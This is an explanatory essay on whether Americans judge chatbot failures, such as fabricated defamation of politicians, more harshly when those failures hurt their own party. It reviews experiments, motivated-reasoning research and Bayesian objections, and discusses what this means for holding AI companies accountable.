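# Partisan selectivity in public judgments of AI misbehavior and its effect on accountability

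## What selective judgment of AI failures means and how it is measured

Partisan selectivity in judgments of AI means judging the same failure of an AI model more harshly when it hurts one's own political side than when it hurts the other. Psychologists and political scientists have long studied this habit in judgments of politicians, policies and research. They have only recently begun to study it in judgments of chatbots, and most of the evidence comes from the United States.

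In a hypothetical case, a voter asks a chatbot about a Democratic senator, and it falsely says that prosecutors have charged her with taking bribes. In a second version, the senator is a Republican and everything else is the same. A person who holds both answers to one standard will condemn them equally. A Democrat who is furious about the first answer but indifferent to the second is judging selectively, and so is a Republican who does the reverse.

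The false charge is an *AI failure*, meaning an output or action of an AI model that breaks a standard most people accept. Other examples are insults, unequal treatment and fabricated facts. The senator is the *target*, meaning the person, party or group that the failure hurts. The *maker* is the company that built the model, including any political reputation it has. An answer on tax policy that a Republican finds too liberal is not an AI failure, because it breaks no shared standard.

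*Accountability* is the chance that people notice the failure, attribute it to whoever is responsible, and see a penalty or correction follow. In the senator's case, her staff might find the answer, a reporter might trace it to the company's model, and the company might repair the model or pay damages.

Real AI failures can be similar, but they don't come in pairs that differ only in the target's party. In a letter to Google's chief executive on October 30, 2025, the Republican senator Blackburn (2025) complained that the company's Gemma model, when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, had made up a story about a state trooper and linked to news articles that did not exist. Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes a case a year later, in which Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated a misconduct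 claim from a fake video about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas. But Gemma invented its story, while the claim about Talarico came from a video that researchers traced to a Russia-linked group. Blackburn was also a sitting senator who had confronted a Google vice president at a hearing the day before she wrote, while Talarico was a candidate in a race where voting had already begun. If Republicans were angrier about her case than about his, the reason might be party or any of these other differences. Only an experiment can change the target while keeping everything else the same.

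### Four things a study can vary

Few experiments on AI have done that. Researchers have varied the target, the maker, the party using the AI or the slant of the output, and readers can easily mistake a finding about one of these for a finding about another.

The senator case changes the target: who gets hurt, and nothing else. That is the direct test of partisan selectivity.

Other experiments change the maker, or what people believe about it. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to fact-checks they knew Grok had written, but knowing that Perplexity had written them produced no such split. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) kept the chatbot the same and changed its reputation. All 2,144 respondents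 talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party's sources. The strongest version of the warning, which added a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party, cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%.

The two experiments show that a maker's political reputation changes how much people believe its model, but participants did not judge failures that hurt one party or the other. A Republican could trust Grok much more than Perplexity and still think it equally bad for Grok to defame a Democrat or a Republican.

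In the last of three studies in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) varied which party used AI deceptively. The 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents read about deceptive uses by Democrats, deceptive uses by Republicans, or nothing at all. The guilty party lost no significant favorability, even among its opponents. This does not show that people would also spare a company whose chatbot defamed a senator, because a party in a campaign deceives on purpose and uses AI as its tool. The experiment also cannot separate loyalty to the culprit from sympathy for the victim, because changing the culprit from Democrats to Republicans usually changes the victim as well, and both motives then favor the same judgment. The invented chatbot has no party behind it, so it avoids this problem.

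Other research measures perceived slant, meaning how far readers think a model's answer favors one political side. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall collected 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans, who compared answers by 24 models on 30 political topics. Readers, including many Democrats, rated nearly all the models as left-leaning. They did not see the models' names, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), so the ratings do not measure the makers' reputations. The ratings are also weak evidence about blame, because a Democrat can notice a left-leaning slant without minding it, and most of the topics concerned values that facts cannot settle.

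*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes another experiment on slant. Each participant checked four news headlines with a chatbot of one political leaning and four with a chatbot of the opposite leaning, and rated their trust in each headline before and after. The design crosses the chatbot's politics with the user's, as a test of selectivity must, but it lacks the other thing such a test needs, an AI failure that harms someone.

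### The two-by-two design and the selectivity score

Ratings from one party alone cannot show whether its members are biased. Suppose an experimenter shows the senator story only to Democrats and asks how strongly they condemn the answer, from 0 to 100. They rate the version with the Democratic senator 80 and the version with the Republican 60. The gap could reflect bias, or the story about the Democrat could be worse for another reason. For example, she might be up for election next month while the Republican has announced his retirement.

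The remedy is to split both Democrats and Republicans into two groups, one judging a failure that hurts a Democrat and the other judging a failure that hurts a Republican. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu et al., 2018) gathers 51 experiments of this kind from other areas of politics. Ditto and colleagues call the method a matched-information design because the two versions are as alike as possible except for the side they favor. In one experiment (Cohen, 2003), Democrats and Republicans judged the same welfare policy, which most congressional Democrats supported in one version and most congressional Republicans supported in the other. Both groups liked the policy better when their own party supported it. Ditto and colleagues measure bias as the difference between evaluations of the two versions.

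The selectivity score applies that idea to condemnation. For each party, take its average condemnation when its own side is hurt and subtract its average condemnation when the other side is hurt. Then average the two gaps:

selectivity score = ½ × [(Democrats on Democratic target − Democrats on Republican target) + (Republicans on Republican target − Republicans on Democratic target)]

If Republicans rate the failure at 75 when it hurts a Republican and at 55 when it hurts a Democrat, their gap is 20 points. The Democrats' gap is also 20, so the score is 20. If the version that hurts a Republican is then made noticeably milder, both parties rate that version 10 points lower.

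| | Democrat hurt | Republican hurt | Own side minus other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, original story | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Republicans, original story | 55 | 75 | 20 |
| Democrats, milder Republican version | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Republicans, milder Republican version | 55 | 65 | 10 |

The Democrats' gap grows by 10 points to 30 and the Republicans' gap shrinks by 10 points to 10, so the average is still 20. Averaging cancels any difference in severity that both parties see to the same extent, whatever its size. General harshness does not affect the average either. If Democrats condemned every AI failure 15 points more than Republicans do, both of the Democrats' ratings would rise by 15 points and their gap would not change.

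The separate gaps have no such protection. In the lower half of the table, both parties are equally selective but one story is milder, so someone who saw only that half could wrongly report that Democrats are three times as selective as Republicans. To compare the parties, an experimenter needs an outside estimate of the difference in severity, which independents can provide. If they rate the Democratic version 10 points above the Republican one, correcting for those 10 points returns both parties' gaps to 20. This assumes that independents favor neither party.

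Comparing partisans with independents also helps show whether a gap comes from excusing one's own side or from judging the other side more harshly. *Mine is a likable rogue, yours is a degenerate criminal* (Claassen and Ensley, 2017) describes a 2010 experiment, not involving AI, with a national sample of 1,000 Americans. Participants read about a campaign that stole yard signs or made automated calls with false information about voting hours. The versions differed only in which party's campaign was guilty, and the victim's party changed with it. Partisans judged their own party's tricks about as independents did but judged the other party's more harshly, so the gap came mainly from harshness toward the other party rather than from excusing their own.

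The same check would matter a good deal for AI failures. If independents rate both senator stories at 60, Democrats' ratings of 80 and 60 reflect only extra anger on behalf of their own side. Ratings of 60 and 40 would give the same gap of 20, but Democrats would then be judging the chatbot more leniently when it defames a Republican. The score is the same in both cases. It also doesn't measure how strongly people condemn the failure overall, since it is zero whether all four groups answer 90 or all four answer 10. A very grave failure can hide selectivity too, because ratings close to 100 leave little room for a gap.

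The score also includes differences in what the parties believe, though arguably it should not. Blackburn wrote of a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures" in Google's models. A Republican who believes this has a reason to treat a false charge against a Republican as a symptom of bias and one against a Democrat as an accident, while a Democrat who does not believe it has no such reason. Because the belief follows party lines, its effect does not cancel out, and it raises the score even if both people apply the same standard. Ditto and colleagues concede that explanations of this sort are notoriously hard to rule out. They recommend matching the two versions closely and asking about the quality of the particular item instead of the conclusion it supports. For the chatbot, that would mean asking how wrong the answer about the senator was, not how much people trust the company.

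### How judgments reach the makers

A rating in a survey costs a company nothing. Judgments reach makers mainly through user ratings, custom, the press and the law.

Ratings are the most direct way for users' judgments to affect a model's behavior. Users mark answers as good or bad, and companies can use these ratings in preference training, which adjusts a model to give answers that are scored highly by people or by another model trained on people's ratings.

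Custom means people's choice to use a product or leave it. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention a young "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organizers. It arose from political donations by AI companies and their executives, so it concerns the makers' conduct rather than a failure of the model. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's own experiment, the strongest warning of bias had a small effect, lowering people's willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again by a fifth of a standard deviation.

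Press coverage can make an AI failure known far beyond the person it harmed. Fortune's *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (2025) covered Senator Blackburn's complaint and opened with advice to technology companies to ensure that a new model won't defame lawmakers.

Law includes both court cases and government action. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google for libel over statements its AI tools generated about him. Calvert (2026) explains in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* that the case depends partly on a novel theory for proving actual malice, which in American law means that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Governments can also set requirements for AI as regulators or buyers, as President Trump did with an executive order against "woke AI" in federal agencies.

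How much accountability these routes provide depends on how strictly the term is defined. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), limits it to relationships in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Blackburn's letter meets much of this definition. She set Google a deadline for a written explanation, and Google withdrew Gemma from its Studio platform, as reported in Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator*. A customer who cancels a subscription without asking for an explanation falls outside Bovens's definition. The company still loses revenue, though, so a wider definition that includes cancellations is more useful for studying whether AI failures get corrected.

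People can also condemn a misuse of AI without penalizing the party responsible. Jungherr and colleagues found that people disapproved of deceptive campaign uses of AI, but the guilty parties' favorability stayed roughly the same. Support grew instead for stricter AI regulation, up to a ban on AI development, which could affect the entire industry.

### Two disputes

The first dispute is whether people judge AI failures selectively at all. The 51 experiments that Ditto and colleagues reviewed point to a modest bias on both the left and the right, but none of them concerned AI, and critics doubt that they measured bias. Baron and Jost argued that the participants were updating rationally, weighing new information in light of what they already believed. Ditto and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that they had picked the studies least open to this objection. The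 same dispute applies to judgments of chatbots, because people may share a standard and still disagree about how often AI models treat their side unfairly or about what the maker intended.

The second dispute is whether selectivity, if it exists, weakens accountability. In the original story, the side hurt by a failure always condemns it strongly (80 or 75), and the other side condemns it more mildly. Strong condemnation from one side may be enough. Blackburn had strong partisan reasons to pursue Google, and she got a model withdrawn. But a company that has angered only half the public may be able to wait out the criticism, or appease whichever half holds power. Much depends on how people try to hold the company accountable. A lawsuit needs only one determined plaintiff, and the other side's indifference does little to stop it. Ratings combine the judgments of many users, so each indifferent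 user helps the company.

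## The view that people judge AI failures by which side they hurt

The argument that people judge AI failures selectively extends older research on politics. If a Democrat is more lenient toward a governor who breaks the rules when the breach helps Democrats, there is little reason to expect her to judge a chatbot more consistently. The argument requires both that people generally judge selectively in politics and that AI failures allow them to do the same.

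### Motivated reasoning

The usual explanation for selective judgment is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. People with directional goals still think, but the goal affects which memories, beliefs and rules come to mind. Someone who wants to believe she will do well at university remembers her successes more readily than her failures, and so sincerely concludes that she will.

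Kunda also argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. In experiments she ran with Sanitioso and Fong, extraverts and introverts both rated themselves as more extraverted after learning that extraversion was useful than after learning that introversion was. But the extraverts always rated themselves well above the introverts, which suggests that people's existing knowledge of themselves limited how far their ratings moved.

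People can more easily believe what they want when the facts are vague. Kunda cites work by Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, who found that people are more likely to rate themselves above average on traits with no fixed meaning, and do so less when they have to use a specific definition. A Republican who reads that a chatbot invented a bribery charge against a Democratic senator would therefore struggle to believe that prosecutors really had charged her, since he could look it up, but he could more easily decide that the mistake was trivial.

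In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) studied how people respond to arguments they dislike. In two experiments, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University, each student rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. Taber and Lodge told the students to set their feelings aside and warned them they would have to explain the controversy to other students. The students still tended to rate the arguments for their own side as stronger. Those who knew most about politics, or felt most strongly, spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. In the second experiment, students wrote down more thoughts about the arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of these thoughts were objections.

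In a separate task, the students could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments, each labeled with the name of a group whose position they knew. The most knowledgeable third chose arguments from groups on their own side 70% to 75% of the time.

Students with little political knowledge or weak opinions mostly showed much less bias. If AI failures follow the same pattern, selectivity will be strongest among people who follow politics closely, who are probably also the most likely to circulate a chatbot's answer or complain to the company. But results from about 260 students at one university can't establish how large the bias is among Americans generally.

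### How large the bias is

The best source on the size of this bias is the review by Ditto and colleagues, which covers 51 experiments with 18,815 participants. The average bias was r = .245, where r is the correlation between how favorably people evaluate something and whether it suits their side. It would be 0 if the two were unrelated and 1 if nothing else affected the evaluation. Squaring r shows that about 6% of the variation in evaluations is associated with whether something suits people's side.

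Six percent sounds negligible, but the same figure looks larger as a gap between groups. Suppose half the participants judge a version that suits their side, the other half judge a version that doesn't, and the ratings in each half follow a bell curve. The gap between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.49 / 0.97 ≈ 0.51

In a random pair with one person from each half, the person with the welcome version will give the more favorable rating about 64% of the time, instead of 50%. On the senator example's 0-to-100 condemnation scale, with a standard deviation of 25 points, the gap would be about 13 points. A bias of that size could turn "very wrong" into "fairly wrong" for many people, but it would rarely turn outrage into indifference.

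Liberals (r = .235) and conservatives (r = .255) were about equally biased, but the size of the bias varied much more between experiments. It was statistically significant in 39 of the 51 samples, and Ditto and colleagues estimate that 95% of true effects lie between .003 and .486, or from almost zero to about 28 points of condemnation. They compared topics, types of participant and types of information but couldn't explain this variation, so the average doesn't reliably predict the bias on a new subject, including AI. The average may also be somewhat high, since published experiments averaged .266 and unpublished ones .139, although a statistical test showed no sign of missing studies.

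In 27 of the review's experiments, researchers changed the source, for example which party supported a policy. In the other 24 they changed the content, for example whether a study found that the death penalty deters murder. The average bias was .251 for source and .236 for content. Participants who judged a death-penalty study had a belief to defend but no ally to protect or opponent to punish, and they were about as biased as the rest. This gives some reason to expect partisan selectivity even when the culprit is a chatbot that has defamed a senator but belongs to no party. The evidence is indirect, though, because many of the content experiments measured how people rated research, not how they assigned blame for a harm. It also remains open to Baron and Jost's objection about rational updating.

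### Changing only the speaker or the beneficiary

A June 2021 poll shows that knowing who wrote a statement can change how people judge it. Morning Consult asked 1,994 registered voters whether two recent, contested tweets by members of Congress were antisemitic (*Voters Are Slightly More Likely to See Antisemitism in Ilhan Omar’s Latest*, 2021). In one, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, compared a vaccination logo for employees to the gold star that the Nazis made Jews wear. In the other, Ilhan Omar, a Democrat, listed the United States, Hamas, Israel, Afghanistan and the Taliban together as having committed atrocities. Half of the voters read only that "a member of Congress" had written each tweet, and half saw the author's name and party.

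The full results are in Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #210691* (2021). The table gives the percentage of each group who called the tweet very or somewhat antisemitic.

| | Greene's tweet, no name | Greene's tweet, named | Omar's tweet, no name | Omar's tweet, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 64 | 72 | 31 | 27 |
| Independents | 53 | 49 | 26 | 28 |
| Republicans | 55 | 41 | 36 | 47 |

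Among Republicans, condemnation of Greene's tweet fell 14 points when her name appeared, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points. The share who called it "not at all" antisemitic rose by 9 points, and the share with no opinion rose by 5. Omar's name raised Republican condemnation of her tweet by 11 points. Among Democrats, condemnation rose 8 points for Greene's tweet and fell 4 points for Omar's, though the 4-point drop is small enough to be chance. Condemnation among independents barely changed.

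Republicans reacted more strongly to the names than Democrats did. Morning Consult points out that 57% of Republicans had an unfavorable view of Omar, while 49% of Democrats had one of Greene. The difference between the parties could also be partly chance, because each half of the sample had only 350 to 400 people from each party. The poll probably understates the effect of a name, since some voters in the first half must have recognized the tweets from the news. But it varied who was speaking, so it is only indirect evidence that people judge AI failures by who is harmed.

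Experiments on undemocratic acts come closer to testing this view, because they change which party an act helps or hurts. Paul Teas, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, ran two of them, with 2,352 participants in all, for *Partisan or Principled?* (2025). Petrova (2026) describes both in *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party*. In the first, 980 people read three invented news stories about officials who sharply cut the time for mail-in voting, ignored warnings about hacked voting machines, or vetoed a popular bill from the other party. Depending on the version, the act helped the reader's party, hurt it, or had no stated effect on either party. Members of both parties opposed an act less when it helped their side and more when it hurt their side.

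In that experiment, Republicans' opposition dropped more sharply than Democrats' when their own party stood to gain. Republicans also objected less than Democrats to the limits on mail-in voting even when their party gained nothing, which selectivity can't explain.

Teas then tested 1,372 people with two other acts. In one, a governor cut election funding so that polling places in certain areas closed. In the other, a president labeled a domestic political group as terrorists, which barred its members from office. Democrats and Republicans reacted almost identically, and both were still selective. Teas concluded that the earlier difference came from years of political fighting over mail-in ballots rather than from a weaker Republican commitment to democracy. Similarly, AI failures that party leaders have already fought over, such as alleged censorship of conservatives, might make one party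 appear more selective than the other, while a false bribery charge would not.

These shifts mostly occur among people who already disapprove. *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a study of antidemocratic attitudes among Americans, found that majorities of both parties opposed every violation of democratic norms in the survey, and that the parties differed by at most 5.2 percentage points on any item. With differences that small, people in both parties seem to share the same moral standards but apply them more strictly in some cases than in others.

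### Five judgments where an excuse can enter

Everything so far is about how people judge other people or arguments, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation. Selectivity could enter any of five judgments people make about an AI failure: whether it happened, whether it was a fault, how bad it was, who is to blame and what should follow. A person who doesn't want to pursue the matter needs an excuse on only one of them.

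Small biases could therefore add up. Suppose that at each of the five steps, 90% of the people whose side was hurt decide against the AI company, and 80% of the people on the other side do. If the steps are independent, 59% of the first group (0.9⁵) and 33% of the second (0.8⁵) end up wanting a penalty, so a 10-point gap at each step becomes a 26-point gap at the end. But if the same people are lenient at every step, the final gap stays at 10 points.

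Partisans may disagree about whether an AI failure happened at all. Dolan (2024), in *Partisanship trumps ethics*, reports a study in which partisans were more tolerant of their own leaders for denying or justifying misconduct than for admitting it. AI makes sincere doubt easier. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and companies keep changing the models, so a person who repeats the question a day later may get a harmless answer. Often the only evidence is a screenshot, which is easy to fake. Someone who tries the question once, sees nothing wrong and decides the screenshot is a forgery can feel objective because he checked, though he might have tried ten times if the answer had defamed a senator he supports.

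Researchers disagree about whether partisans fail to see breaches that favor their side or see them and accept them. In the *Rationalizing Democracy* experiments, right-wing respondents rated undemocratic acts by their own side as at least as democratic as ordinary left-wing behavior that broke no rules, so they seem not to have seen a breach at all. But Republicans in Teas's first experiment rated the acts that helped them as fair, though not as more democratic, as if they saw the breach and accepted it. In *Love Blinds?*, Huang (2026) found that supporters of the winning side were less likely to judge norm violations by whether their party would benefit, which lends some support to the first account.

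The simplest way to deny that a chatbot did something wrong is to call its output true. A chatbot belongs to no party and was trained on an enormous amount of text, so a user can treat a smear as the finding of a neutral observer. He can also take an insult as frankness, or unequal treatment of two politicians as an accurate reflection of how they differ. Kunda's limit suggests that these excuses will fail more often for an invented prosecution, which anyone can check, than for an insult. If so, experiments that use only fabricated facts will find less selectivity than experiments that use insults or unequal treatment.

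The public often can't judge how much harm a chatbot's false answer did, because only the company can tell how many users received something similar. It is usually easier to find out who heard a politician's remark. The senator's supporters can imagine thousands of voters reading the false charge, and her opponents can imagine one person with an odd question. Both guesses are consistent with what the public knows. Her opponents can also cite the familiar warning that chatbots make mistakes and say that no sensible reader would have believed the answer.

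Greene wrote her own tweet, but many people contribute to a chatbot's answer, including the user who wrote the prompt, the company that built the model, the people who wrote the text it learned from and the owners of the websites it searched. Someone who doesn't want to blame Google for Gemma's story about Senator Blackburn can blame the user for asking whether anyone had accused her of rape. In the Talarico case, they can blame the people who made the fake video. They can also call the failure a bug, which implies that nobody intended it. Such explanations are often partly right, which makes them useful for motivated reasoning. The injured side can use the same uncertainty to claim that an accident was deliberate.

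Selectivity about blame may not show up in ratings of the AI's answer. Democrats and Republicans could agree that Gemma's story was disgraceful while only Republicans wanted Google punished for it. A survey question about how wrong the story was would then show no selectivity, even though the two parties were putting very different pressure on the company.

Condemnation does not always lead to a penalty, as Jungherr and colleagues found with deceptive campaigns. *Republican voters show leniency toward moral misconduct by party members, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) covers research on how much voters want to punish politicians for moral violations. As an easy alternative to punishment, AI companies can block the offending answer, sometimes within hours. This satisfies people who were never very angry, but the injured side may still want damages or the withdrawal of the model.

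Opinions about a penalty may also depend on who would impose it. In *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat*, Americans were more willing to support policies that erode democratic norms when a hypothetical scenario put their own party in power. *It's Not Just Trump* found a similar pattern in surveys taken under every president from 2006 to 2021. A Republican who wants the Trump administration to punish Google over Blackburn might therefore call it an abuse of power if a Democratic administration punished Google over Talarico.

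## The view that people share standards and differ for other reasons

Critics of the research on partisan bias argue that much of what looks like selectivity has other explanations. Two people may condemn the same chatbot answer to different degrees, without either favoring a party, because they disagree about whether the company intended it or which harms are worst. Some people may also overstate their anger in surveys to support their side.

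### Agreement when nobody is named

In January 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,133 American adults whether publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do each of 15 things. Democrats and Republicans mostly gave similar answers. The table shows the percentage who said "should not be allowed" for seven of the uses in YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026).

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
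|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend how people should vote | 74 | 67 | 78 |
| Make "undressed" images of real adults | 83 | 77 | 80 |
| Generate hate speech against protected groups | 92 | 78 | 84 |
| Identify private individuals in images without their consent | 84 | 71 | 80 |
| Give instructions for making weapons | 89 | 76 | 80 |
| Give definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans | 69 | 59 | 58 |
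| Make sexually explicit content of children | 95 | 88 | 94 |

With only about 320 to 360 people from each party, gaps of three or four points could easily be due to chance. The widest gap, 11 points, was over medical diagnoses, which is not usually a partisan question. The gap on hate speech was 8 points, but only 7% of Republicans wanted to allow it, compared with 4% of Democrats. About half of that gap came from Republicans who said they didn't know.

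The same respondents disagreed sharply about Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok. Among Republicans, 67% had a favorable view of him, compared with 8% of Democrats. Democrats were also more likely to say that most major social media platforms don't regulate posts strictly enough (70%, compared with 47% of Republicans).

YouGov repeated the questions in April for *AI Usage* (2026). Democrats and Republicans were again close on hate speech (91% and 86%) and voting advice (75% and 72%), but the gap on undressed images of adults grew from 3 points to 12 (80% and 68%). The change is uncertain because only about 190 to 240 people from each party answered each of these questions. Still, agreement on undressed images may be weaker than the January figures suggest.

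Americans also seem to underestimate how much they agree on basic morality. Puryear, Kubin and colleagues found in eight studies that Democrats and Republicans overestimate how many of their opponents approve of things like embezzlement and child pornography (*People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*).

However, none of YouGov's questions names a target. A Democrat and a Republican who both want to ban hate speech against "protected groups" may be picturing different groups. Both may oppose undressed images of real adults and still react differently when the woman pictured is a member of Congress from one of their parties.

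Research on moral values has had the same problem. In a standard questionnaire, people rate how much it matters whether "someone" acted unfairly, without being told who. Eriksson, Simpson and Strimling, in *Political double standards in reliance on moral foundations*, rewrote the questions to name the people or groups involved. Conservatives then gave a moral principle more weight when the victims were corporations or other conservatives, and less when the same groups were the culprits. Liberals did the same for the news media and other liberals. YouGov's results are therefore compatible with selectivity, and mainly count against the cruder idea that supporters of one party see nothing wrong with these uses of AI.

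### Different beliefs about what happened

People who share a standard can still disagree about the facts. Suppose a chatbot summarizes the careers of two candidates, praising one and mocking the other. One reader distrusts the company and puts the chance that the slight was deliberate at 0.7, while another puts it at 0.2. Both then learn that the company rewrote the chatbot's instructions on politics a week earlier. They agree that this is twice as likely if the slight was deliberate as if it was an accident. Under Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, each reader should double the odds:

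- First reader: 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, which doubles to 4.67, a probability of 0.82
- Second reader: 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, which doubles to 0.50, a probability of 0.33

Both readers move in the same direction by about the same amount, which Coppock (2019) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* is how people generally respond to persuasive information. But they are still 49 points apart. If both would rate an accident at 40 on the condemnation scale and a deliberate slight at 90, and they weight each rating by its probability, the first reader's overall rating is 81 and the second's is 57. This 24-point gap is wider than the 20-point gap in the example of the defamed senator, even though both readers used the same standard and handled the evidence correctly.

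More evidence would bring them together. After five independent pieces of evidence of that strength, they would be at 0.99 and 0.89.

Baron and Jost reasoned this way in *False Equivalence* (2019) when they objected that what Ditto and colleagues had measured was "not, in fact, an irrational bias". *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives an everyday example. If a friend who lives near Berkeley says a coyote walked past her house, you believe her. If she says it was a polar bear, you assume she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating, although her word is the only evidence in both cases.

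Ditto and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that prior beliefs should affect how likely people think a claim is after they have seen the evidence, but not how good they think the evidence is. Someone who rated evidence only by whether it fit his views could never discover that he was wrong. They had therefore left out experiments that measured only general attitudes.

They also pointed out that psychologists accept the same method as evidence of sexism when people rate an essay lower because a woman wrote it. When they described one of four such findings to each of 401 online workers, more than 90% of those who saw each finding called it bias. The survey shows how people use the word "bias", but not whether the judgments are irrational.

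The distinction between a claim and the evidence for it is also less clean than the reply suggests, because people often don't know how good the evidence is. Suppose a watchdog group reports that a chatbot insults Republicans more often than Democrats. Two readers both give the group's test a 50% chance of being sound. A sound test always gets the right answer, and a broken one gives a random answer, like a coin flip. If *p* is the chance a reader had given to the chatbot being biased in this way, the chance that the test is sound, given its result, is

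0.5*p* / (0.5*p* + 0.5 × 0.5) = *p* / (*p* + 0.5)

A reader who started at *p* = 0.8 should now think the test is probably sound (0.62), while one who started at 0.2 should think it is probably broken (0.29). Their different starting points are enough to produce this disagreement, even if neither reader has a motive to favor one conclusion.

Ditto and colleagues have a stronger case when people judge something they can see in full. In one of their examples, people accepted an unclear mark on a ballot as a valid vote if it was for their own candidate but not if it was for the opponent. In another, people who watched a video of a protest were more likely to think it met the legal definition of intimidation if they opposed the protesters' cause. A general belief that one's own side has better people isn't a reasonable basis for deciding whether a pen mark counts. But Ditto and colleagues concede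 that it can be reasonable to trust a party's view of an unfamiliar policy.

An AI failure has elements of both situations. Anyone can read the false bribery charge against the senator and judge how bad it is, much as they would judge the ballot. But to judge its cause and reach, they have to rely on what they already believe about the company.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this problem affects the two most common kinds of experiment in the field. One switches a study's conclusion, and the other switches which party supports a policy. Either switch changes what people want to believe, but also other things that affect their reasoning, such as how well the information fits their existing beliefs. An experiment that switches which party an AI failure targets has the same weakness if people think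 the AI's maker is more hostile to one party than the other.

### Experiments that try to separate beliefs from motives

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found a way around this problem. The order in which a person learns two facts shouldn't affect her final opinion if she reasons well, but it might if she wants her party to be right, because she can only dismiss arguments against her party's position once she knows what that position is.

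In Little and Nunnari's first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans read about six real state ballot measures, such as Colorado's 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting. Every measure had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully present it as backed by Democrats and opposed by Republicans, or the reverse. Participants also read an argument for or against the measure, either before or after they saw the politicians' positions.

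People's intention to vote for a measure was about 12 points higher when the politicians they saw supporting it came from their own party. The effect was no larger when they saw the politicians first, and the results rule out an increase of more than about 1 point. Participants rated arguments as more persuasive when these fit their existing opinion. Researchers often take this as a sign of bias, but Little and Nunnari point out that people who sincerely trusted their own judgment would do the same.

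In the second experiment, another 1,500 people wrote arguments for or against three of the measures, with their side chosen at random. This time it mattered whether they learned their side before or after reading the background information. People who argued for a measure ended up more favorable to it than people who argued against it, by about 12 points if they learned their side beforehand and about 7 points if they learned it afterward. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may distort people's reasoning more than party loyalty does. If that holds for AI failures, a voter who answers a survey question about the defamed senator may judge fairly even if an activist who spends the evening arguing about her online does not.

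The first experiment used measures that weren't associated with either party, so it provides little evidence about subjects on which people already know their party's position. The test also can't detect motives that shaped people's beliefs before it began. A man might believe Google is hostile to conservatives because he wanted to, but still treat all new evidence fairly, and the order of the facts would make no difference to him.

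Some experiments do find bias after accounting for prior beliefs. Little and Nunnari describe one by Thaler (2024), in which people first gave an estimate that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true value was higher or lower than their estimate. Since they considered both equally likely, the message's direction gave them no reason to trust or distrust it, but they still tended to trust messages that pointed in the direction they preferred.

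Better information seems to reduce the influence of party. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and McKay (2026) report two large experiments in which people relied less on a party's position when they had information about the policy itself. Thinking harder had no such effect. This suggests that people partly use party as a substitute for facts they don't have. *Bayesian or biased?* describes research in which people who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the conclusions of an unbiased reasoner. In Taber and Lodge's experiments, by contrast, the students who knew most about politics were the most biased, though political knowledge is different from analytic thinking.

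Clear facts can even turn people against their own side. During a national survey in Britain, a video came out about "Partygate", the scandal over gatherings at Downing Street that broke Covid rules. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, found that even supporters of the governing party then rated the government's handling of Covid lower and were less likely to say they would vote for it. Supporters of the opposing party changed little, probably because their opinion of the government was already low. Onishi argues that people turn against their own side when both the evidence of serious misconduct and the responsibility for it are clear. With AI failures, it is often unclear who is responsible, and sometimes the evidence of misconduct is unclear too.

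Tone may matter too. In the experiments in *The Fairest Test*, mild counterarguments tailored to each participant's beliefs made people less certain of strongly held views, but vitriolic ones made their views more extreme. People who first hear about an AI failure from an angry post may therefore react in a more partisan way than people who read a neutral description in a survey.

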